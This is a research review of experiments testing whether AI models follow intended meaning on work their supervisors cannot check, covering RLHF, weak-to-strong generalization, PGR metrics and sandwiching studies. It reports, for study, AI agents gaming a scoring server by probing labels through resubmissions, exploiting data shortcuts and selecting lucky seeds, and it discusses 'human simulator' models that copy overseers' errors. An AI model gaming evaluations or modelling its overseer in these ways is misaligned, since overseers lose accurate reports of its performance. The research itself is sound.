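# Experiments to test whether AI models follow intent where their supervisors cannot check

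## The question and the terms needed to test it

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer requests. Developers then teach it to follow instructions by showing it good responses, indicating which of its own responses are better, and adjusting it accordingly. The person or model that supplies these examples and judgments is the supervisor, and a more capable model that learns from them is the student.

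AI models now write software and analyses that their supervisors cannot fully assess. Supervisors can correct only what they can judge, so nobody has shown the model how to follow instructions on this work. The model may still do what the person wanted, or it may have learned some other rule that gave the same results in training but gives different ones where nobody can check. Researchers have built several kinds of experiment to find out which happens. All of them need cases that the experimenter can judge but the supervisor cannot.

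### How human judgments train a model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that current ones are based on. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team adjusted the model to make those responses more probable. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

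Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine responses. The team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any response a score. If the scores of two responses differ by d, the reward model puts the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one at

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two responses have equal scores, a labeler is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by 2 points, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. In the last step, the model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifted the model toward higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version. The whole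 procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In that last step, a reward model scores the responses, extrapolating from those the labelers ranked to ones they never saw. The ordinary method therefore relies on some generalization beyond what people have checked, even on easy tasks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer stage that developers now add, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This helps where such a check exists, but elsewhere the reward remains, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

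RLHF rewards responses a supervisor would approve, as a proxy for what the user intended. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, but noted that the labelers were not the users and could misjudge what a user meant. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes the target more explicitly as models that stay faithful to human intent in situations their instructions do not address. But approval is evidence that a response follows intent only as far as the supervisor can tell what the response does.

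### Beyond the supervisor's competence

A supervisor's competence is the set of cases that the supervisor can judge correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human readers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

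Developers can leave out the cases a supervisor cannot judge reliably and train only on the rest. The training data then don't show how the student should behave on the omitted cases, so several rules that differ on those cases fit the data equally well. If developers instead include these cases with the supervisor's labels, some labels will be wrong. The rule that fits best then reproduces the supervisor's mistakes, and training penalizes the student for right answers where the supervisor is wrong.

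### Four explanations for one behavior

Suppose a clinic manager wants to send each patient one letter and tells a model, "Delete the duplicate entries from this patient list." During training, the manager checks lists of twenty entries, which occasionally contain an exact copy of an entry. The model deletes the copy and the manager approves. The model could have earned that approval by following any of at least four rules.

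The student may have learned the intended reading, which is what the person giving the instruction wanted done. Here, that person wanted each patient to appear exactly once. The purpose of the instruction determines the intended reading, regardless of how the manager later judges a particular list. A student shows intent generalization if it acts on the intended reading in cases the supervisor could not check during training.

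Or it may have learned the literal reading, which is what the words mean if their purpose is ignored. On this reading, a duplicate entry is one that repeats another exactly.

In supervisor modeling, the student answers as the supervisor would judge, errors included. Suppose the manager checks a list by comparing only names and birth dates, which works well for twenty entries. A student that had learned to predict the manager's verdicts would use the same comparison on every list, including those where it fails.

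The remaining candidate is the model's pretraining prior, which does not depend on the manager. It consists of the answers the model already favors before any supervision, because of the text it was pretrained on. If most code on the internet for cleaning mailing lists keeps one row per email address, the model may do the same.

Now the clinic takes over the records of three hospitals, and the list grows to 200,000 entries. The manager cannot check it, though the model can compare treatment histories across the whole file. The four rules no longer agree:

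| Pair of entries | Intended reading | Literal reading | Supervisor modeling | Pretraining prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, as in training | delete one | delete one | delete one | delete one |
| One woman under her maiden and married names, with two email addresses | delete one | keep both | keep both | keep both |
| Two men with the same name and birth date, with different email addresses | keep both | keep both | delete one | keep both |
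| A married couple sharing an email address | keep both | keep both | keep both | delete one |

Exact copies cannot show which rule the student has learned, no matter how many the manager checks, but the other three pairs can. A diagnostic item is a test case on which the rival explanations predict different answers. The table shows that an item may be diagnostic for only some rivals. For example, a student that keeps both men has not applied the manager's comparison, but it might be following the intended reading, the literal one or its pretraining prior. An experimenter therefore needs a set of items that together distinguish each explanation from every other.

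Scoring the items also requires ground truth, which is the correct answer that the experimenter knows but withholds from the supervisor and the student. For the patient list, it might come from national identity numbers that the experimenter removed from the file before the test. A student may not follow the same rule on every item. It could interpret the instruction as intended for familiar kinds of record but follow habit for unfamiliar ones, so experiments usually have to estimate how often each explanation holds.

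The pretraining prior is the easiest of the four to overlook, because good responses often look like ordinary text. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. A reward model trained on normal examples might learn to recognize responses that follow the instruction, or responses that resemble what people write on the internet. To distinguish the two, they wrote items such as a request to name an animal that barks, with a ban on capital letters and a remark that using capitals would earn $100. A person in a typical piece of internet text might well use capitals to get the money, even though the instruction forbids it. They also measured the prior directly, by recording which of two responses the model predicted better before any fine-tuning. This gives a baseline for measuring what the supervisor's labels add.

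### The human simulator

The worry about supervisor modeling comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery with plans too complicated for its owners to follow, and the owners see only what a camera shows. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show next. To do that well, it must somehow represent what is happening in the room, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. To access this knowledge, the owners train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply trustworthy answers only for simple situations, and they hope the reporter will stay honest in complicated ones.

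Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts the system's internal picture of the room into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In simple situations people conclude correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either one. But if a thief later swaps the diamond for a fake that looks right on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the owners' labels contained mistakes, the human simulator would fit the data better than the direct translator, because it would copy those mistakes.

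Christiano and colleagues looked for worst cases, rejecting a training method if they could describe any plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it might fail. They said it was not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. More recent work also concerns worst cases. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a model that learns to say whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Every training label is right, so a model that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say both score perfectly. The two give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Because the evaluator might instead be a program or a committee, Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an "evaluation simulator". They prove that correct training labels alone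 cannot rule it out if the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training cases.

The proof assumes that the training method does not favor one student over another when both perform equally well in training. Real methods may do so, because some rules may be easier for a network to learn than others. Directly translating what a model already represents could be one of the easier rules, or it could be harder than predicting people, since so much of pretraining consists of predicting what people write. The proof shows that a human simulator is possible but not how often training would produce one, so the question needs experiments. The distinction also still guides new training methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from it and proposes training under many grades of oversight, aiming to draw out, in later use, what the model knows about how an ideal evaluator would judge.

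### A weak model in place of the human

Researchers cannot yet observe people supervising models that surpass them at everything. They can test human supervisors on questions that experts can answer, which is called sandwiching, but human labor makes this slow. Burns and colleagues proposed a faster analogy, in which a small model takes the human's place and supervises a more capable one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short account of the same work, frames the question as whether the strong model will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" on problems where the supervisor's labels are incomplete or flawed.

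The set-up takes three training runs. The experimenter first fine-tunes the small model on ground truth, then has it label fresh examples, on some of which it errs. A large pretrained model, the student, learns from those labels without seeing the correct answers. Finally the experimenter trains another copy of the same large model on ground truth. This copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do if nothing were wrong with its supervision. Comparing the three scores on the same test gives the performance gap recovered:

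PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

If the supervisor answers 60 percent of the test correctly, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative value. PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores are close. If they are 88 and 90 percent, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

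Burns and colleagues saw reasons to expect either a low value or a high one. The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and a student that did so perfectly would also reproduce the errors. But a model that can write complicated code should already represent, in some form, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only need to draw out that knowledge rather than teach it. In their experiments, the students usually outscored their supervisors, and other researchers adopted the set-up. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it a "workhorse" for the study of imperfect supervision.

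But PGR is an average over a test, so a high score does not show which rule the student follows. Burns and colleagues named two ways their analogy may make the student look better than it should, and each corresponds to one of the four explanations. The first is "imitation saliency". Pretraining gives a large model much more practice at predicting people than at predicting small models, so supervisor modeling may be rarer in these experiments than it would be with human supervisors. The second is "pretraining leakage". The student has probably seen similar questions with good human answers in its pretraining text, so it can beat its supervisor by relying on its pretraining prior, and the score will look the same as it would for intent generalization. The literal reading hardly applies, because in most of their tasks, such as classification questions and chess puzzles, what the supervisor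 "intends" is simply the correct label, and there is no instruction to misread.

### Weighing a result

More than one explanation can produce the same score, so experimenters use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. If a student following the intended reading would merge the woman's two entries nine times in ten, and a student modeling the manager would do so only once in ten, then a merge has a ratio of 9 in favor of the intended reading. A result equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and favors neither.

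Those probabilities are guesses until someone has tried the test on a student whose rule is known. A positive control is a student that the experimenter builds to have the fault the test looks for, for instance by training it to copy a supervisor's errors. If the test misses the fault in that student, its result on an ordinary student is very weak evidence of whether that student has the fault.

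## Models supervised by weaker models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models on labels produced by much smaller models in three kinds of task. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Most later experiments of this kind follow the same design.

### Language benchmarks, chess and reward modeling

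Most of the evidence came from 22 public language benchmarks covering ethics, common sense, science and the sentiment of a text. The team turned every question into a yes/no question, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, so that guessing scores 50 percent. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and the student on the other half. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, so the student could also learn how sure the supervisor was.

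Students almost always outscored their supervisors. PGR exceeded 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student far larger, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. It rose with both student size and supervisor size.

In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but reached more than 0.4 when the supervisor and student were similar in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language benchmarks. Burns and colleagues got better results with bootstrapping, in which the small model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

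Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. The student had to predict which of two responses a human labeler had preferred, on data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. It rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the labelers' preferences. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, but they used the ground truth to find that moment, and a real supervisor would not have it. Burns and colleagues did not establish why reward modeling went so much worse than the language benchmarks. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the student agreed with the labelers, not that it followed users' intent.

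One smaller experiment addressed the worry that students had already seen the answers in their pretraining text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a classifier built on DINO, a network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of test images correctly, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. Human labels seen in pretraining therefore cannot explain the student's gain over AlexNet, but answers seen in pretraining could have contributed to the gains in the language experiments.

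### The confidence loss

Ordinary training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. On the reward modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the training data. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end.

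Burns and colleagues tried to counter this by changing the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For a yes/no item x, their confidence loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), s(x)).

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and s(x) is the student's own answer, which is f(x) rounded to 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when the student's probability p equals the target q. The weight α, which sets how much the student's own answer counts, rose from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the items in each batch counted as yes, which suited their balanced datasets.

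The formula is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · s(x). Suppose α is 0.75, the supervisor assigns yes a probability of 0.2, and the student assigns it 0.9, which rounds to 1. The blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student keeps its answer. Ordinary training would use 0.2 as the target and move the student toward the supervisor's answer. If the student leans toward no, its answer rounds to 0 and the blended label is 0.05, so the student becomes more confident in the answer it shares with the supervisor.

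With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss gives more weight to the student's own answers, regardless of what produced them, and has no term for what the supervisor meant. On these benchmarks, a large model's confident answers are mostly correct. If pretraining has left a student confidently wrong, the same loss would keep the supervisor's labels from correcting the error.

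### Which errors the students repeated

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Under ordinary training, this agreement rate was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must have made some of the same mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 percent of items and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, both are wrong on at least 10 percent.

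On language items the supervisor got wrong, larger students repeated its answer less often than smaller ones. In chess and reward modeling, larger students also agreed with the supervisor less overall. This was unexpected, since a larger network has more capacity to fit its labels. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

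In these experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, whereas agreement should have risen if greater capability simply made students better at predicting their supervisors. But human errors may be much easier to predict than a small model's. Burns and colleagues explored how much the predictability of errors matters by altering the labels and, in an extreme case, writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt.

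A student can also represent correct answers internally that it does not output. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recover the correct answers on some of the language tasks. The probe was right 72 percent of the time on the pretrained model. After the model had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, a probe fitted to ground truth was right 78 percent of the time, noticeably more often than the student itself. Training the full model on ground truth reached 82 percent. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the model's internal activity.

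### Replications on open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. The supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Llama 3 8B, had eight billion. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly on them. PGR was positive on the other 21.

The team then tried to improve on ordinary training, mostly without success. They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result. They also used probes to find labels that clashed with the student's internal activity, and either dropped or replaced them. Neither approach helped consistently. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 result, because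 Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at roughly these model sizes.

EleutherAI attributes the positive scores to the student's pretraining prior. The supervisor produced the training labels, so they fit its habits better than they fit the truth. The student still ends up closer to the truth because it starts out leaning more toward the truth than toward those habits. If this is right, a positive PGR owes at least as much to the prior as to anything the student learned about the supervisor's intent.

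More recent experiments have made the 2023 pattern look less regular. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained open reward models from two model families on six preference datasets. With ordinary training, the student beat its supervisor in nine of the twelve combinations and did worse in three. Training with the confidence loss scored lower than ordinary training in six. In one case the student was only 0.82 percentage points better than its supervisor, yet its PGR was about 10 because the ceiling model was barely better than the supervisor.

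Le and colleagues also tested each student on preference data from other sources. On this data, the weakly supervised students scored on average 6.4 points lower than models trained on correct labels for it. Most of that shortfall was not due to weak supervision, because students trained on correct labels from the original dataset also fell 5.2 points short. An experiment that changes both the supervisor and the type of test item therefore needs a student trained on correct labels as a control, so that researchers don't attribute ordinary transfer difficulties to the supervisor.

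In all of these experiments the supervisor labels data much like the data it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies supervisors that label unfamiliar data, which is closer to supervising tasks beyond their competence. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of image distortion tested.

### Automated researchers

The highest published scores come from AI agents working to maximize PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied whether agents could do alignment research by themselves. They chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem because it has a single numerical score. The supervisor was again a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student a newer one with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two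 chat responses people had preferred.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and submitting predictions to a server that returned their PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods relied heavily on what the student already knew. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity, without labels, for a direction that separated true from false. It used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of that direction meant "true" and to choose which training examples to trust, and later adjusted the student to give consistent answers whichever order the two responses came in. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and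 in those cases used the answer the student had favored before training. Both are reasonable ways to draw out a model's knowledge, but with either one the student may still be answering mostly from its pretraining prior.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports uneven results for two methods that the researchers applied to new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 at judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's own answers from before training, which were much weaker on code.

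Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that scored 0.78, so we can't tell from this trial how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token.

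Some of the agents' high scores had nothing to do with supervision. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to pick it. On the coding task, agents grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors, or ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted labels from the scoring server by changing the answer to a single item, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected them.

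Seed selection is harder to rule out. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds give slightly different students. In an extreme case, an agent trained many students, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Suppose 100 students each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent errors on a 1,000-item test. By chance alone, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the best student would on average score about 3 points above its true accuracy. If supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, choosing that student would add roughly 0.16 to PGR with no real improvement. Students trained on the same labels share many errors, so one round of selection would usually add less, but the agents could go through many rounds.

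Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, conclude from work in which agents optimize against alignment metrics that a person still has to judge whether the agents improved the property the metric stands for or only the metric. For PGR, that property would be the student's tendency to do what its supervisor meant, and two students with very different tendencies can have the same PGR.

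### Two students with the same score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items. The supervisor is right on 700 and the ceiling model on 900. Two students trained on the supervisor's labels are each right on 800, so both have a PGR of (800 − 700) / (900 − 700) = 0.5.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right (700 items) | 680 | 560 |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong (300 items) | 120 | 240 |
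| Total right | 800 | 800 |
| Supervisor's errors repeated | 180 (60%) | 60 (20%) |

A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so a student that gets an item wrong when the supervisor did too has repeated the supervisor's error. Student A corrected 120 of the supervisor's errors and got 20 items wrong that the supervisor had right. Student B corrected 240 and got 140 wrong that the supervisor had right. Both students therefore answered 100 more items correctly than the supervisor, and the numerator of performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only that difference.

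Student A's answers closely follow the supervisor's. It is wrong on 3 percent of the items that the supervisor gets right and 60 percent of those that the supervisor gets wrong. Student B is wrong on 20 percent of each group, so its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. This may be intent generalization, but the result would be the same if Student B had learned nothing from the labels and was already 80 percent accurate before training.

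### Agreement on the supervisor's errors

Experiments should therefore report, alongside every PGR, the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. A student may repeat an error because it learned to answer as the supervisor does, or because the item is hard and it would have got it wrong anyway. The share alone does not distinguish these two causes.

The ceiling model helps separate them because it was not trained on the supervisor's labels. In the example, it gets only 100 items wrong. Even if all 100 were among the supervisor's 300 errors, it would repeat just 33 percent of those errors. Items too hard even for a well-trained student can therefore explain at most 33 percentage points of Student A's 60 percent. The rest must come from how Student A was trained, either because it learned the supervisor's errors or because the weak labels failed to bring out its full ability.

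*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to trace where a student's gains come from, sorting items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answer them correctly. When a student is right on an item that the ceiling model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong, it must be using its own latent knowledge. When it is right on an item that only the supervisor gets right, this suggests that it learned from the supervisor. On the training data, knowledge from the supervisor mattered at least as much as the student's own. On new test items, the students resembled the ceiling model more than the supervisor, though they still showed some of the supervisor's knowledge.

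### What the student could do beforehand

To judge whether Student B learned anything from its supervisor, we need to know how it scored before training. A zero-shot baseline is the pretrained student's score when it gets only a written prompt, with no labels or examples.

How much a student appears to learn from weak labels can depend heavily on the baseline. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. In one pairing, the supervisor scored 43.1 percent, a student with 13 billion parameters scored 74.7 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling was 81.2 percent, which gives a PGR of 0.83. But the student had scored 73.8 percent before training, which would already give a PGR of 0.81. Training on the weak labels closed only 12 percent of the gap between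 the student's initial score and the ceiling.

Weak labels are sometimes more informative. Another student in the same experiments, from the Qwen3 family, rose from 79.4 to 86.0 percent. Its ceiling was 87.0 percent, so it achieved 87 percent of the available improvement. In chess, however, Burns and colleagues found that some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training.

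The prompt has to be good. A pretrained model may fail a test merely because the prompt doesn't make clear what form the answer should take, and then training on almost any labels would look like a gain. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses an optimized prompt that makes a pretrained model behave like an assistant, which raises its zero-shot score substantially. Wen and colleagues included a similar baseline.

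Comparing a student's answers item by item before and after training is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose that, of the 300 items the supervisor got wrong, Student A answered 200 correctly before training and only 120 afterwards. At least 80 of its answers changed from the truth to the supervisor's mistake, which is much better evidence of supervisor modeling than the 60 percent alone. The strongest evidence against supervisor modeling comes from items that the supervisor and the untrained student both got wrong but the trained student gets right, because neither copying the supervisor nor keeping its earlier answers would produce those successes. Some of them will still be luck, because any further training changes some answers. An experimenter can estimate how many by training other copies of the student on labels unrelated to the task.

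### Ground truth that cannot leak

Both measures work only if the student cannot find the correct answers through a shortcut. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty in the coding data, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. The agents then found that correctness was linked to which model had written each program. Researchers can check for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on superficial features, such as an answer's length, source or frequency, and seeing whether it beats chance. If it does, a student may answer correctly where the supervisor erred without having understood the task.

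Testing on harder items from the same source is not a sufficient safeguard. Wen and colleagues set aside more difficult mathematics and coding problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data passed that test too, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend a final test on entirely new datasets.

The final test should also return its score only once. Limiting submissions had little effect in Anthropic's experiment unless the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work, because the agents used their submissions more carefully. Burns and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem in 2023. They consulted ground truth many times while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks until the end. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026),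 a follow-up to the Anthropic study, takes a similar precaution. Its agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the researchers then tested the best methods on a held-back benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements held up in both tests.

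## Human supervisors with answers held by experts

Burns and colleagues warned that a student model may copy human mistakes more readily than those of a small model. To test this, researchers need human supervisors and an expert who withholds the correct answers until the end of the experiment.

### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) developed it into an experimental method. Scalable oversight is supervision that still works when a model knows more than its supervisors. In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability at the task lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of experts. The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, without help from the experts or from anything experts have written. The experts take part only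 at the end, when they score the result.

Cotra's own example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any clinician could read, along with discredited studies and social media posts about health. People with no medical training would have to get sound advice from it without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. They might accept only answers that the model repeats under many different prompts and supports with consistent evidence. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, clinicians would compare the result with a model that clinicians supervised. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone who supervises a model more capable than every available expert, except that clinicians can check afterwards whether their supervision worked.

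Experiments of this kind can test whether help, usually from the model itself, improves the non-experts' judgment, or whether a student trained on their unaided judgments gets cases right that they got wrong. These questions are largely separate. Even if help made supervisors much more accurate, it would not show what a student does on the cases they still misjudge, and a student might follow their intent on those cases even if no form of help improved their judgment. Intent generalization concerns what the student does after training, but most sandwiching experiments have trained no student and have measured only the effect of help.

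### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions at levels from high school to professional. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. These participants had five minutes, though reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and then 100 different questions alone. The assistant was a model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes.

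| Percent correct | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone with its best prompting method. They had worked out ways to question it. On exam questions, some asked whether each option was true or false, in a new conversation each time so the model could not build on its earlier answers. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

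The experiment relaxed Cotra's proposal in three ways. Participants could talk to the model but not train it. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which supervisors working beyond their competence would never see. This feedback probably helped little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

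The researchers also excluded one person from each group. One had scored 84 percent on the exam questions without help, and the other had scored 89 percent on the stories. Both had outperformed the model, so the sandwiching setup did not apply to them. Excluding them was reasonable, but as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it makes it harder to observe cases where assistance doesn't help.

Participants also became too confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54 to 80 percent with the model's help. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, on 84 of the questions but was right on only 81 percent of those.

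### Deferring to the model

A person can score well with an assistant without checking anything it says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the 2022 transcripts and suggested that many participants answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication Bowman's team ran with a stronger model.

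The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and people get more of them wrong anyway. But a rough calculation shows how much deference could explain. Suppose participants know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which matches the observed 57.2 percent if k is about 0.43. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2 percent of those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 percent, close to the actual 75.4. The model may well have been less accurate on questions that people could not answer, which would lower the prediction, but deference alone could still account for much of the gain.

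It explains the results on the stories less well. The same calculation predicts 72 percent, almost 5 points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants had no time to read the stories, so they could seldom rely on what they already knew. Asking for quotations and checking them may have helped participants.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with harder questions. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and the people using it were right 69 percent of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both options reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

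In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done as well by accepting all its answers.

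The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones. The lists were part of the problem, because for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the listed points would lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Both experiments tested simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as debates over several rounds.

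### Supervisors who adopt the model's errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar problem with newer models. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by a model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

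Without help, people were right on 62.5 percent of items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have scored 78 percent.

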